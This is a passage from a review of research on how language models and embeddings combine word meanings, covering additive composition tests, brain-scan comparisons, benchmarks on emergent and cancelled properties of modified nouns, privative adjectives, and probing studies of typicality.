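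### What a high cosine leaves out

When the cosine between a phrase's vector and its prediction is 0.85, about 28% of the vector's squared length is unexplained. The best multiple of the prediction accounts for a share of the squared length equal to the square of the cosine, which leaves 1 − 0.85². The unexplained share is about 63% for compounds with OpenAI's vectors, where the mean cosine is 0.609. For adjective-noun phrases, it ranges from roughly 15% with Google's vectors to 51% with OpenAI's.

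The effects that psychologists have found could easily fit into this remainder. Most of a full description of a wooden spoon would follow from "wooden" and "spoon", and the fact that it is probably large would be only a small part. In the CLIP experiments by Uselis and colleagues, what the sums missed was enough to tell which colour went with which shape. But the remainder could also contain only uninteresting information, such as traces of spelling or the length of the text, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

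The prediction may also explain less than it appears to, because part of what it explains is common to all texts. Suppose random pairs of phrases have a cosine of 0.5 because a shared component makes up half of every vector's squared length. A prediction that gets this component right and has a cosine of 0.85 with the phrase's actual vector still misses 28% of the squared length, which is more than half of the 50% that distinguishes one phrase from another.

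A cosine can be misleading without a baseline. BERT's 0.891 for addition on compounds is the highest of the four models, but random pairs of its compounds score nearly as high. Nagar and colleagues measured the separation between real predictions and random pairs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. For addition, it was 0.289 with BERT and between 0.819 and 0.829 with the other three, and they conclude that BERT is much less compositional. For the newer models, however, the divergence is nearly the same for a mean cosine of 0.609 as for one of 0.922, so it seems to have reached its ceiling. It shows that addition does far better than chance, but not how much of a phrase's vector it fails to predict.

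Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, built a baseline into a related test. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues about everyday services, each labelled with three or four concepts such as "location" or "genre". The sentences had 90 different combinations of labels. They averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination, fitted one vector per concept on 89 of the averages, and predicted the last one as a sum. Then they shuffled the labels and did it again:

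| Embedding | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Right answer in the nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% |
| OpenAI (small) | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% |

Llama 2 has by far the highest cosine and the smallest improvement over shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, the right answer was among the nearest five only 4–5% of the time, so addition clearly captures something in all three. Guo and colleagues tested an older method, word2vec, by splitting 278 words into roots and suffixes, such as weight + y + ly for "weightily", and found a mean cosine of 0.44, which is better than chance but low. The tasks are too different to show that newer embeddings are more additive than older ones. Averaging about 27 sentences per combination also removes much of what an individual phrase could add.

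The same researchers tested BERT at several stages of training. Before any training, the cosine was 0.988 with both real and shuffled labels. After 20,000 steps, it was 0.879 with real labels and 0.772 with shuffled ones. Nagar and colleagues take the good results for "zoodough" to mean that additive structure comes from a model's architecture and not from its training. The cosines suggest that training matters, since the real labels did better than the shuffled ones only after it. But even the untrained network put the right answer in the nearest five 44% of the time, as often as after a million steps. A network with random weights still keeps some information about each word, and a sum of vectors can reflect that information without representing meaning.

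### From text embeddings to language models

The vectors in the last two tests each represent a whole text, whereas the three accounts concern the hidden state at the noun. Researchers often get a single vector by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens, as Guo and colleagues did for SBERT and Llama 2. Averaging itself makes the result partly additive. In a left-to-right model, half of the average for "red ball" is the state for "red", which "ball" cannot affect. The companies also train their embedding products to place similar texts close together, which is a different task from predicting the next word.

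Zhang and McCoy tested both kinds of model on the same sentences. They combined 77 occupations and five verbs into 29,645 sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef." For each model, they fitted a tensor product code that binds each word to its role as subject, verb or object, and tested it on sentences not used in the fitting. For the language models, they used the final-layer hidden state at the full stop. They measured the fit by R², the share of variance explained, which avoids the narrow-cone problem because it excludes whatever all the vectors have in common.

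| Type | Model | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | ModernBERT | 0.94 |
| Embedding model | EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 |
| Embedding model | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 |
| Language model | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 |
| Language model | Qwen3-8B | 0.71 |
| Language model | OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 |

Since the three roles are fixed, the fitted formula amounts to

h = s + v + o + c

with one vector for the subject, one for the verb, one for the object and a constant. "Linguist" as a subject adds the same vector whatever the linguist does and to whom. The three words fully determine each sentence, so nearly all the variance that this formula misses must come from interactions between them, unless the fitting stopped short of the best solution. That is 6–10% in the embedding models but 26–36% in the language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models do worse because nobody trained their state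 at the full stop to summarise a sentence.

They also compared offsets directly. In ModernBERT, replacing one subject with another moved the vector in similar directions in different sentences (mean cosine 0.89). In a separate fit of the embedding models, they left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on sentences with these nouns in the roles left out, so a noun's vector as an object helps to predict its vector as a subject.

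This is the best evidence here about language models that generate text, and it shows a larger interaction than the embedding products would suggest. But the sentences combine a subject with a verb, rather than a modifier with a head noun. A linguist who sees a chef is much the same kind of thing as a linguist who helps one, so there is less reason for a noun's representation to change in these sentences than in "wooden spoon".

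### The same rules tested on brain scans

Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality in the semantic network*, tested similar rules against brain activity. They reanalysed scans of 85 people from four studies in which participants read two-word combinations, mostly of two nouns, such as "ski jacket". They combined word2vec vectors by addition, by entry-by-entry multiplication, or by the general additive form again, with one matrix for modifiers and one for head nouns, both fitted on 4,429 compounds.

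A brain region does not produce word2vec vectors, so they compared patterns of similarity instead. For every pair of phrases, they computed how different the two vectors were under a given rule and how different the two patterns of brain activity were. If a region combines words by that rule, pairs that are similar under the rule should also produce similar activity. They correlated the two sets of differences after controlling for spelling, word frequency, concreteness and scanning run. The Z scores below show how consistently the correlation was above zero across people, and scores above about 2.24 are significant:

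| Brain region | Addition | Multiplication | Fitted matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left inferior frontal gyrus | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| Left anterior temporal lobe | 1.39 | 2.09 | 0.21 |
| Left angular gyrus | 3.56 | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| Right angular gyrus | 1.32 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Multiplication matched a frontal region important for language, and addition matched a region in the parietal lobe. In a wider search of the areas involved in meaning, only multiplication gave significant results, in the same frontal region and in the left middle superior temporal sulcus. Multiplication also matched the frontal region in 23 people who only had to notice whether a word was repeated from the previous phrase. Ciapparelli and colleagues conclude that the frontal region combines meanings automatically. They interpret a match with addition as a sign that both words are active without being combined.

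The difference between the rules is less clear than this suggests. In the frontal region, multiplication scored 2.30 and addition 2.00. These scores fall on either side of the threshold, but the gap is weak evidence that one rule is better. Each participant also saw each phrase only once, which makes the estimates of activity noisy.

Multiplication succeeds here after failing completely on embeddings, but the two tests measure different things. The embedding test compares the product with the phrase's real vector, while the brain test only compares products with each other. Roughly, two products are similar if both the first words and the second words are similar, whereas two sums are fairly similar if either pair is. The frontal region may therefore respond alike to two phrases only when both words match in meaning, as one would expect of a region that represents the combination.

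None of the four studies scanned people reading the single words, so none could add the activity for one word to the activity for the other. Ciapparelli and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Baron and Osherson that combined activity patterns in a similar way, using pictures of faces. In the left anterior temporal lobe, multiplying the patterns for properties such as "female" and "adult" predicted the pattern for "woman". Adding the patterns also predicted it, both there and in many other regions.

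Adding people's ratings of an adjective and a noun predicted their ratings of the combined phrase better than multiplying them did. In *A Brain-Based Feature Model of Adjective-Noun Composition*, Shay and Raizada asked people how strongly words and phrases evoked sound, colour, motion, shape and handling. They then combined the ratings for each adjective and noun and looked for the matching phrase among 60. The correct phrase ranked 7.6th on average with addition and 13.4th with multiplication.

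## Question-answering tests: what language models infer from modified nouns

Psychologists have learned most of what they know about conceptual combination by asking people questions, and researchers can put the same questions to language models. In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) argue that any model of how people represent word meaning has to handle conceptual combination. People who hear "butter knife", for example, take it to mean a short, blunt knife made for butter or cheese. Lake and Murphy list five things that representations of words should support: describing a scene, choosing words to suit one's goals, following instructions, producing and understanding new combinations, and changing one's beliefs after hearing something.

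In Lake and Murphy's view, a word points to a concept, which gives access to what a person knows about the thing, such as how often a dog needs to go out. So a model of word meaning has to both place the vector for "apartment dog" close to the vectors of similar phrases and supply the knowledge from which a listener can infer that the dog is probably small. They thought that the language systems of 2020 captured the similarity of words fairly well but could not combine words flexibly enough.

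As with other behaviour, a model's answers show which inferences it can draw from a phrase but not how it stores the phrase.

### Properties kept, gained and cancelled

*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built around three kinds of property. A component property is one that the phrase keeps from one of its words, such as the redness of an apple on a toothpick. An emergent property is new to the phrase, such as the instability of that apple. A cancelled property is one that the phrase loses, such as crispness when an apple is rotten.

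To find phrases, the researchers collected 51 million sentences that compare things using "like" or "as", such as one that compares an unstable economy to an apple on a toothpick. They removed phrases listed in ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense knowledge, and kept about 136,000 sentences with a combination of two single-word concepts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted ten properties from each sentence, and another model filtered out the implausible ones. GPT-4o-mini then classified some properties as belonging to the phrase but to neither word, and these became the candidates for emergent properties. Comparisons rarely mention properties that a thing lacks, so to find cancelled properties, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini lists of the head noun's properties and had it select those that the phrase lacked.

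Three human raters made the final decision on each emergent or cancelled candidate, and one rater did so for each component candidate. The final set has 12,315 items, of which 8,201 are component properties, 2,501 are emergent and 1,613 are cancelled. Most of the phrases are unusual. Their two words typically occur together about half as often as chance would predict, whereas the words in ConceptNet's two-word entries occur together more than fifty times as often as chance. The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for emergent candidates and 0.41 for cancelled ones. Agreement was still only about 0.5 when new raters checked a sample of the final items.

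The benchmark has three tasks. In property induction, a model reads a phrase and names an emergent or cancelled property. In noun phrase completion, it gets a head noun and a property, such as "apple" and "rare", and adds a modifier that makes the property emerge. "Blue apple" is a good answer because blue apples are rare, although neither blue things nor apples are. In type prediction, the model classifies a given property of a phrase.

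GPT-4o scored the answers to the first two tasks. It rated how strongly the phrase, the head noun and the modifier each have the property, and the emergence score is

E = max(R_phrase − max(R_noun, R_modifier), 0)

where each R is one of these ratings. The cancellation score reverses the subtraction. In a check on 300 pairs of a concept and a property, GPT-4o's ratings correlated .85 with people's. The scores for six models from 2024, multiplied by 100, were:

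| | Naming an emergent property | Naming a cancelled property | Completing a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| Students | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Benchmark's own answers | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

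The models did worse than students at naming emergent properties and completing phrases, but three of them did better than students at naming cancelled properties. OpenAI's o1, which reasons in text before it answers, almost matched the benchmark's own answers on cancelled properties.

The comparison with people is rough because only five students took part, one to three of them answered each test sheet, and Song and colleagues report the best result. When they picked the best of five answers from o1, its scores rose to 60.9, 78.9 and 49.7, all well above the students' scores. The model could evidently produce good answers, but not reliably on the first try.

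Despite the low scores for completing phrases, GPT-4o's phrases had the property almost as strongly as the students' did (69.8 against 72.5). But one of the two words already suggested the property much more strongly in GPT-4o's phrases (53.1 against 36.4). The researchers give "burned banknote" for "useless" as an example of such a wrong answer. The low scores therefore partly reflect a failure to follow the rules of an unusual task.

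GPT-4o had a similar difficulty with type prediction. It correctly judged whether a phrase had a property about 83% of the time, but chose the right one of four types only 56% of the time. On the three main types, GPT-4o averaged 57% and people averaged 81%. GPT-4o labelled 60% of the component properties as emergent, meaning new to the phrase.

The emergence score compares the phrase with whichever word has the property more strongly, not with the sum of the two, so it does not measure interaction either. If the noun and the modifier each have a property to degree 0.4 and the phrase has it to degree 0.8, the score is 0.4, even though the phrase's value is the sum of the two words' values.

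To improve the answers, Song and colleagues borrowed an idea from the psychology of memory called spreading activation, in which thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall. For "peeled apple", their method starts with "peeled" and "apple" and lists concepts related to each, using the language model, ConceptNet or both. The model then discards concepts that have little to do with the original pair. The method repeats these steps until the list hardly changes, up to five times, and the model then answers with the final list included in its input.

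With ConceptNet as the source, this raised GPT-4o's three scores to 45.8, 63.3 and 26.9. Discarding irrelevant concepts mattered most for cancelled properties, where the score without that step was 55.6. Qwen2.5, however, completed phrases slightly worse with every version of the method than without it. Where the method helped, the gains suggest that the model had relevant knowledge that it did not use when answering directly. But answers produced this way are less informative about hidden states, because a model that first writes out related concepts or a chain of reasoning may assemble an emergent property over many words of text, and the property need not be present in the state at the noun.

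A brief search found no scores on this benchmark from 2026 models, so the gaps between models and students may have closed. Even a 2026 paper, *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard), tested models from 2023 and 2024. The models' answers to prompts were uneven, although probes of their hidden states stayed above chance.

### Is a homemade cat still a cat?

An adjective can cancel membership in the noun's own category. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) studied questions of the form "Is a fake crowd still a crowd?". They used people's answers from a separate study led by Ross, which covered 798 adjective-noun pairs. Six of the adjectives, such as "fake" and "counterfeit", are usually classed as privative, and six, such as "homemade" and "useful", as subsective. About 12 people rated each pair on a scale from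 "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

The answers depended on the noun as well as the adjective. A counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill, but most people accept that a fake watch is a watch. A homemade cake is certainly a cake, but people were doubtful about a homemade cat. Ross's later dissertation, *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs* (2025), concludes that privative readings are not limited to one class of adjectives. "Stone" describes a material, yet a stone lion is not a living lion. These cases count against sorting adjectives into fixed types, and against any account in which "homemade" affects category membership the same way for every noun.

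People's answers vary partly because they imagine different things. For example, a crowd of paid actors is still a crowd, but a row of painted dummies is not. The researchers therefore used two short stories for each of 28 pairs, one written to make the answer yes and the other to make it no. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral, all from 2023 or 2024, gave the intended answer about as often as people did, while smaller models did worse.

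Without a story there is no single right answer, so Ross and colleagues compared the spread of people's ratings with the probabilities that a model gave to the five answers. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

| | Usually privative adjectives | Usually subsective adjectives | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
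| Qwen 2 72B | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Llama 3 70B came reasonably close to people on 75% of the pairs, by the researchers' cutoff of 0.25. But much of this success comes from adjectives like "useful", for which "definitely yes" is nearly always right. For the privative adjectives, the two models with the best overall scores did worse than a baseline that gives every answer the same probability. They answered "definitely yes" too often and hardly ever "unsure". Most of the models also answered "definitely yes" to the question in the paper's title, while people tended to answer "probably yes".

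"Homemade cat" was an extreme case, with a divergence of 1.00. Llama 3 70B favoured "definitely yes", while people's ratings were spread evenly over all the other answers. The researchers then asked the model to write 12 stories about a homemade cat and answer the question for each one. It wrote about knitted and cardboard cats, and the divergence fell to 0.33. The model could therefore draw an inference it had seemed to lack when asked directly, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that an inference is missing. Across all the pairs, however, using stories increased the divergence from 0.17 to 0.24.

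It is also unclear what a model's probabilities should match. Each person gave one rating, and the spread in ratings comes from differences between people. A model that was certain of the most common answer would score badly here, even though many people would agree with it.

### New pairs and the role of memory

A model that stored each familiar phrase as a separate unit, along with what is true of it, should do worse on phrases that were not in its training data. Ross and colleagues tested this with 180 of their adjective-noun pairs, including "counterfeit scarf", that never occur in C4, a large collection of web text that stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. Llama 3 70B matched people's ratings about as well on these pairs as on common ones.

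Memory could still explain this if the model reasons by analogy. If a counterfeit watch is a watch and a counterfeit purse is a purse, the model can infer that a counterfeit scarf is probably a scarf without working out what "counterfeit" does to a scarf. In a follow-up, *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) built a program that reasons this way. It stores people's ratings for 279 common pairs and predicts the rating of a new pair from up to five similar ones.

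On the pairs missing from C4, the program's ratings diverged from people's by 0.25 at best, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. The program did badly on pairs such as "homemade money", where the usual effect of the adjective is misleading. Its errors explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's errors, so the two did not fail on the same pairs. In a further experiment, the researchers asked people to answer by analogy for 96 of the pairs. For several pairs, these ratings differed significantly from those of people not given that instruction.

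Ross and colleagues conclude that neither people nor the best models rely on analogy alone. The evidence from the program is limited, because its memory of 279 pairs is tiny compared with what a language model was trained on, and a richer memory might supply better analogies. But even with unlimited analogies, the program would need a way to measure which nouns are similar in the relevant way, and for "counterfeit" that similarity depends on what makes something a scarf or a dollar bill.

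An earlier experiment gives more reason to suspect that models rely on what they have learned about particular words. Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, asked GPT-3 to explain 38 invented compounds, such as "stew skillet" and "swamp squash". People tend to take the modifier of an artifact as describing its use or how it was made, and the modifier of a plant or animal as describing something essential to it, such as where it lives. The kinds of relation GPT-3 used in its explanations correlated up to .93 with those people used.

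The researchers then replaced the words with nonsense strings. For example, they told GPT-3 that a "gmtomflxri" is a tropical yellow fruit and a "putrlv" is a piece of furniture, and asked what a "gmtomflxri putrlv" is. The correlation fell to .105. About 30% of the excluded answers swapped the head and the modifier, as if a banana table were a kind of banana. GPT-3 may therefore have relied on regularities in how people use particular words, rather than on the difference between artifacts and natural kinds. The comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, however, because people answered only about the real words. GPT-3 is also several generations old.

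### Inheriting properties from a category

A modified noun usually names a narrower kind of thing, so a model that represents "baby ducks" correctly should apply most of what is true of ducks to them. In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested a simpler form of this inference, using invented names in place of modified nouns. A model receives the text "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" and the same text with "penguin" instead of "robin". It passes if it assigns "can fly" a higher probability in the "robin" version. They scored 22 models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, on 13,888 such pairs about animals.

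The models were right 69% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They were no better without the invented name (67%), so many of the errors were about the animals themselves. In a harder version, the sentence about the wug and the robin was followed by a distracting one saying that a dax is a penguin, and the model had to assign flying a higher probability for the wug than for the dax. Average accuracy fell to 47%, or to 59% when the sentence about the penguin came first.

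This is a binding problem, since the model has to keep track of which creature is the robin. The larger left-to-right models did worst, and GPT-J, the largest of the 22, scored 26 points below chance because it tended to choose the creature mentioned last. GPT-3 also scored below chance on a smaller set. These results are mainly of historical interest, because today's models are far better at keeping track of several objects in a text.

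*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) shows how such inheritance can arise in training. The researchers mixed sentences about eight invented things into the ordinary training text of small models. Only the properties these things shared placed them in a hierarchy of categories. When a model learned a new property of one thing, it also came to expect that property of its closest relative, more than it expected properties of things in other categories. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text.

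With the same amount of data, this effect was weaker in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise less because they can memorise each fact separately. The experiment tested related kinds rather than modified nouns, but it is a reason not to assume that property inheritance is stronger in larger models.

### A missing test of the modifier effect

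People are less confident that a noun's usual properties apply when the noun has a modifier. A brief search found no direct test of this "modifier effect" in language models. Researchers could easily run one by giving a model the 160 sentences from the human studies, such as "Ducks have webbed feet" and "Baby ducks have webbed feet", and asking it to rate each from 1 to 10 in a separate conversation. For a finer measure than a single rating, they could average the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. They would also need new sentences, since the published ones and their results may be in the models' training data.

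An alternative is to use the scoring method of COMPS and compare the probability of "have webbed feet" after "Ducks" and after "Baby ducks". But this measures how likely someone is to write the sentence, and people rarely write that baby ducks have webbed feet because there is little reason to mention their age. The oddness of mentioning it also accounts for much of the effect in people. Asking which sentence is more likely to be true, with "equally likely" as an option, would reduce the problem. So would a short passage beforehand establishing that the kind exists.

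A model can rate thousands of sentences, so researchers could also pair every adjective with every noun. Let r be the rating for the noun's usual property, for instance that doves are white or that penguins live in cold climates. The comparison is then

[r(doves) − r(flightless doves)] − [r(penguins) − r(flightless penguins)]

If "flightless" lowers confidence by a fixed amount, the result is zero. If the drop depends on how unusual the adjective is for the noun, as it seems to in the human data, the result is positive. Ratings near the top or bottom of the scale can't move much further in that direction, which could produce a difference even when the underlying effect is the same for both nouns. The researchers should therefore convert the ratings to an unbounded scale before calculating the result.

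A positive result would show that the model's confidence depends on the particular pair of words, but it would not show where in the model the two words combine. Researchers would have to examine the hidden states for the same phrases to find that out.

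## Probing studies: typicality and composition in hidden states

If an adjective changes a noun's prototype, a language model's vectors should contain something like a prototype. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for one by comparing vectors with people's typicality ratings. They digitised ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies, including Rosch's from 1975, and took vectors for the same items from more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

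### Categories without typicality

They used static embeddings and contextual vectors. A static embedding is the vector a model looks up for a word before any layer processes it, so it is the same in every sentence. A contextual vector is a hidden state from a sentence such as "This is a robin." When a word had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

Shani and colleagues used the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, placing each item in the group whose average was nearest. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for contextual vectors at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as high as models a hundred times its size.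 The 0.45 figure is doubtful because the language models' static scores for each set of ratings, given in an appendix, are all below 0.30.

The vectors matched typicality much less well. The table gives the range of correlations with people's ratings over the three studies:

| Model | Static embeddings | Hidden states at the best layer for categories |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .35 to .44 | (no layers) |
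| CLIP's text model | .29 to .53 | .06 to .15 |
| BERT-large | .25 to .38 | −.12 to .15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .11 to .16 | −.14 to .09 |
| Llama 3 70B | .15 to .16 | −.11 to .05 |

Most correlations for models that generate text were below .2, and contextual vectors usually did worse than static ones. Noise in the ratings can't explain the low correlations, at least for Rosch's data, where two random halves of the students agreed almost perfectly. Shani and colleagues conclude that models represent the boundaries of categories but not their internal structure.

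That conclusion depends on whether their measure of typicality is fair. The main text describes it as the cosine between an item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", but the captions of the result tables describe it as the cosine between an item and the average of its group. The average is closer to what psychologists mean by a prototype. The vector for "bird" also reflects the word's other uses, as in "bird flu" and "bird's-eye view".

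Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, while people judging typicality weight some attributes more than others. A model could represent how typical a bird is along one direction that hardly affects the cosine. To look for such a direction, researchers could train a probe to predict people's typicality ratings for some categories and test it on the rest.

The choice of layer makes matters worse. K-means recovers categories best where the members of each category lie close together, which is probably a poor place to look for differences between them. Shani and colleagues see this as a trade-off inside the models, but correlations for every layer would be more informative. (Bolik and colleagues have since tried the overlap between sets of SAE latents as an alternative to the cosine.)

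Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress categories more than people do. They score a grouping by the number of bits it provides about its items plus the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group. Lower scores are better, and the k-means groups scored lower than the human categories. This is unsurprising if Shani and colleagues measured all the distances in the models' own vectors, because k-means, unlike people, forms groups to make those distances small.

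So the cosine is a poor guide to typicality in these models, but they may still represent it in some other form.

### A narrower category as its parent plus an offset

A proposal about how models arrange broad and narrow categories may explain why the cosine does so badly. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe the reasoning of Kiho Park and colleagues, who made the proposal. If someone steers a model from "bird" towards "fish", this should change which kind of animal the model mentions but not the probability that it mentions an animal at all. The vector for "bird" should therefore be the vector for "animal" plus an offset d at right angles to it:

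v(bird) = v(animal) + d, where d · v(animal) ≈ 0

Park and colleagues found that this is roughly how real models arrange such words.

If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, the dot product with v(animal) would be the same for every animal, namely the squared length of v(animal). This makes it a good test of membership and a useless test of typicality. A robin and a penguin would likewise get the same score as birds. The cosine would differ between them, because

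cos = |v(bird)| / √(|v(bird)|² + |d|²)

where d is now the offset from "bird" to "robin" or "penguin". But this only depends on how long the offset is, and there is no obvious reason why the offset for a penguin should be longer. With this geometry, low correlations between cosines and typicality are about what one would expect.

A yellow shovel is also a narrower category of shovel, so the same idea suggests h(yellow shovel) = n + d, with d at right angles to the noun's vector n. This is a weaker claim than the additive account because it keeps the noun's part intact but allows "yellow" to add a different offset to "shovel" than to "lemon". A modification account could also fit, provided the adjective only adds to the noun. "Fake gun" is a harder case because, on the traditional view, it isn't a narrower category of gun.

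The evidence does not yet extend to phrases such as "yellow shovel". Park and colleagues studied the unembedding layer, where a model has one vector for each token it can produce, and "yellow shovel" is not a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to longer names. It fits a linear map from the state of a narrower concept, such as Babe Ruth, at an earlier layer to the state of a broader one, such as baseball player, at a later layer.

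Nava and Wyart explain the geometry by how often words occur together. Words that are close together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of categories, tend to occur near each other in text, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. They prove that vectors built from co-occurrence counts with this pattern first separate the broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then the finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found the same order in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. Near-orthogonal offsets can therefore arise from word statistics alone, so finding them in adjective-noun phrases would not show that the model has a special mechanism for applying an adjective to a noun.

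### What an entailment probe can show

Dhar and colleagues studied phrases directly, with three tasks:

- AddOne asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that the thief was arrested.
- PLANE includes questions about whether an adjective still applies in a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
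- CompComb has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and asks which of the last two is closer in meaning to the first.

They prompted four families of models, each with a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger base model. The table compares the two sizes of base model. Scores are F1 for AddOne and PLANE, and percentage correct for CompComb. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number. Here it is averaged over the two possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is.

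| Models | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 78.0, 78.5 | 36.7, 35.4 | 66.7, 45.9 |
| CodeLlama, 7B and 13B | 78.5, 54.9 | 33.3, 33.3 | 95.6, 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B and 14B | 77.6, 12.6 | 33.3, 38.1 | 77.0, 71.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 78.5, 59.8 | 33.3, 36.8 | 77.0, 45.2 |

Larger models did not reliably do better, and instruction training often lowered the scores. For example, it reduced Llama 2 7B's score on AddOne from 78.0 to 18.0.

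Some of these scores look like what a model would get by giving the same answer to every item. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no, a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 2/3 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which averages 33.33. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which is what a constant answer would get if about 85% of the items had the same label. If Gemma 2 2B gave the same answer every time, the 9B model's lower score doesn't mean it is worse at interpreting adjectives, because it may have been separating the cases with limited success. CompComb is small enough that a ten-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

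Dhar and colleagues then took the hidden states for each question at every fifth layer. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer. For CompComb, they compared vectors without training a probe, and counted an item as correct if, for example, the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". All the models were above chance. On the two tasks with probes, the signal was usually strongest in the middle layers and changed little with size or instruction training. They conclude that models reliably form compositional representations but do not reliably use them, though they acknowledge not testing for a causal link.

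This says little about how the model builds the phrase, because the adjective alone often determines the answer. A thief who is "alleged" may not be a thief, and neither may an "alleged" spy. In PLANE, colours generally carry over to the broader category and sizes generally do not. On the additive account, a linear probe with weights u computes

u · (a + n) = u · a + u · n

so it can succeed simply by giving "alleged" a low score and "new" a high one. The other two accounts are equally compatible with success. The hidden state also represents the whole question, so the model may already have worked out the answer by that point, whatever form the phrase took.

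A probe would be more informative if neither word alone determined the answer. In Medin and Shoben's example, small metal spoons and large wooden spoons are typical, while large metal spoons and small wooden spoons are not. As with the normal and odd colours of lemons and strawberries, a linear probe that separated the typical spoons from the atypical ones would rule out the additive account at that layer. But with only four phrases, even a trivial interaction would be enough for the probe to succeed. Researchers would need many such sets and would need to test the probe on nouns it was not trained on.

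### Where the words combine

Earlier work on BERT gives some evidence of interaction. BERT reads in both directions, so its state at an adjective can depend on the noun that follows. Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, compared sentences that differ only in the noun, such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter". The vectors for adjectives like "French" changed least, followed by those for adjectives like "tall", then "skilled", and those for adjectives like "alleged" and "fake" changed most. When only the person's name changed, the kinds of adjective no longer differed in how much their vectors changed.

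If composition were additive, replacing "surgeon" with "carpenter" should move the hidden state at the adjective by the same vector for every adjective. The unequal changes therefore suggest that the adjective and noun interact, although differences in vector length, which affect cosines, could partly explain them. The pattern also held for invented nouns, which Goodale and Mascarenhas made by sampling new vectors similar to those of real nouns. This result is better explained by a general rule than by memorised phrases.

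The results for the nouns were less clear. If "fake" stretches the meaning of "gun", as Partee proposes, the representations of nouns should change more with adjectives like "fake" than with adjectives like "French". In one model the kind of adjective made hardly any difference, and in another the representations varied most with adjectives like "French".

A left-to-right model can combine a modifier with its noun only at the noun or later. *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* (Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues, 2025) examined where this happens, using 300 noun-noun compounds. In "gas lamp" and "battery lamp", the modifier names what the lamp uses, so the two compounds have the same relation. "Cabin lamp" has a different relation, because the modifier gives the lamp's location. The researchers put the compounds in sentences such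 as "It is a gas lamp and", then measured whether compounds with the same relation had more similar hidden states.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was at most .09 at the modifier, .17 at the head noun and .21 at the next word. The other three left-to-right models also had their highest correlations at the next word, and in three of the four models the peak was in the middle layers. These correlations are low, but some of the information about how two words fit together seems to be easier to read one token after the noun, so a study that looks only at the noun could miss it.

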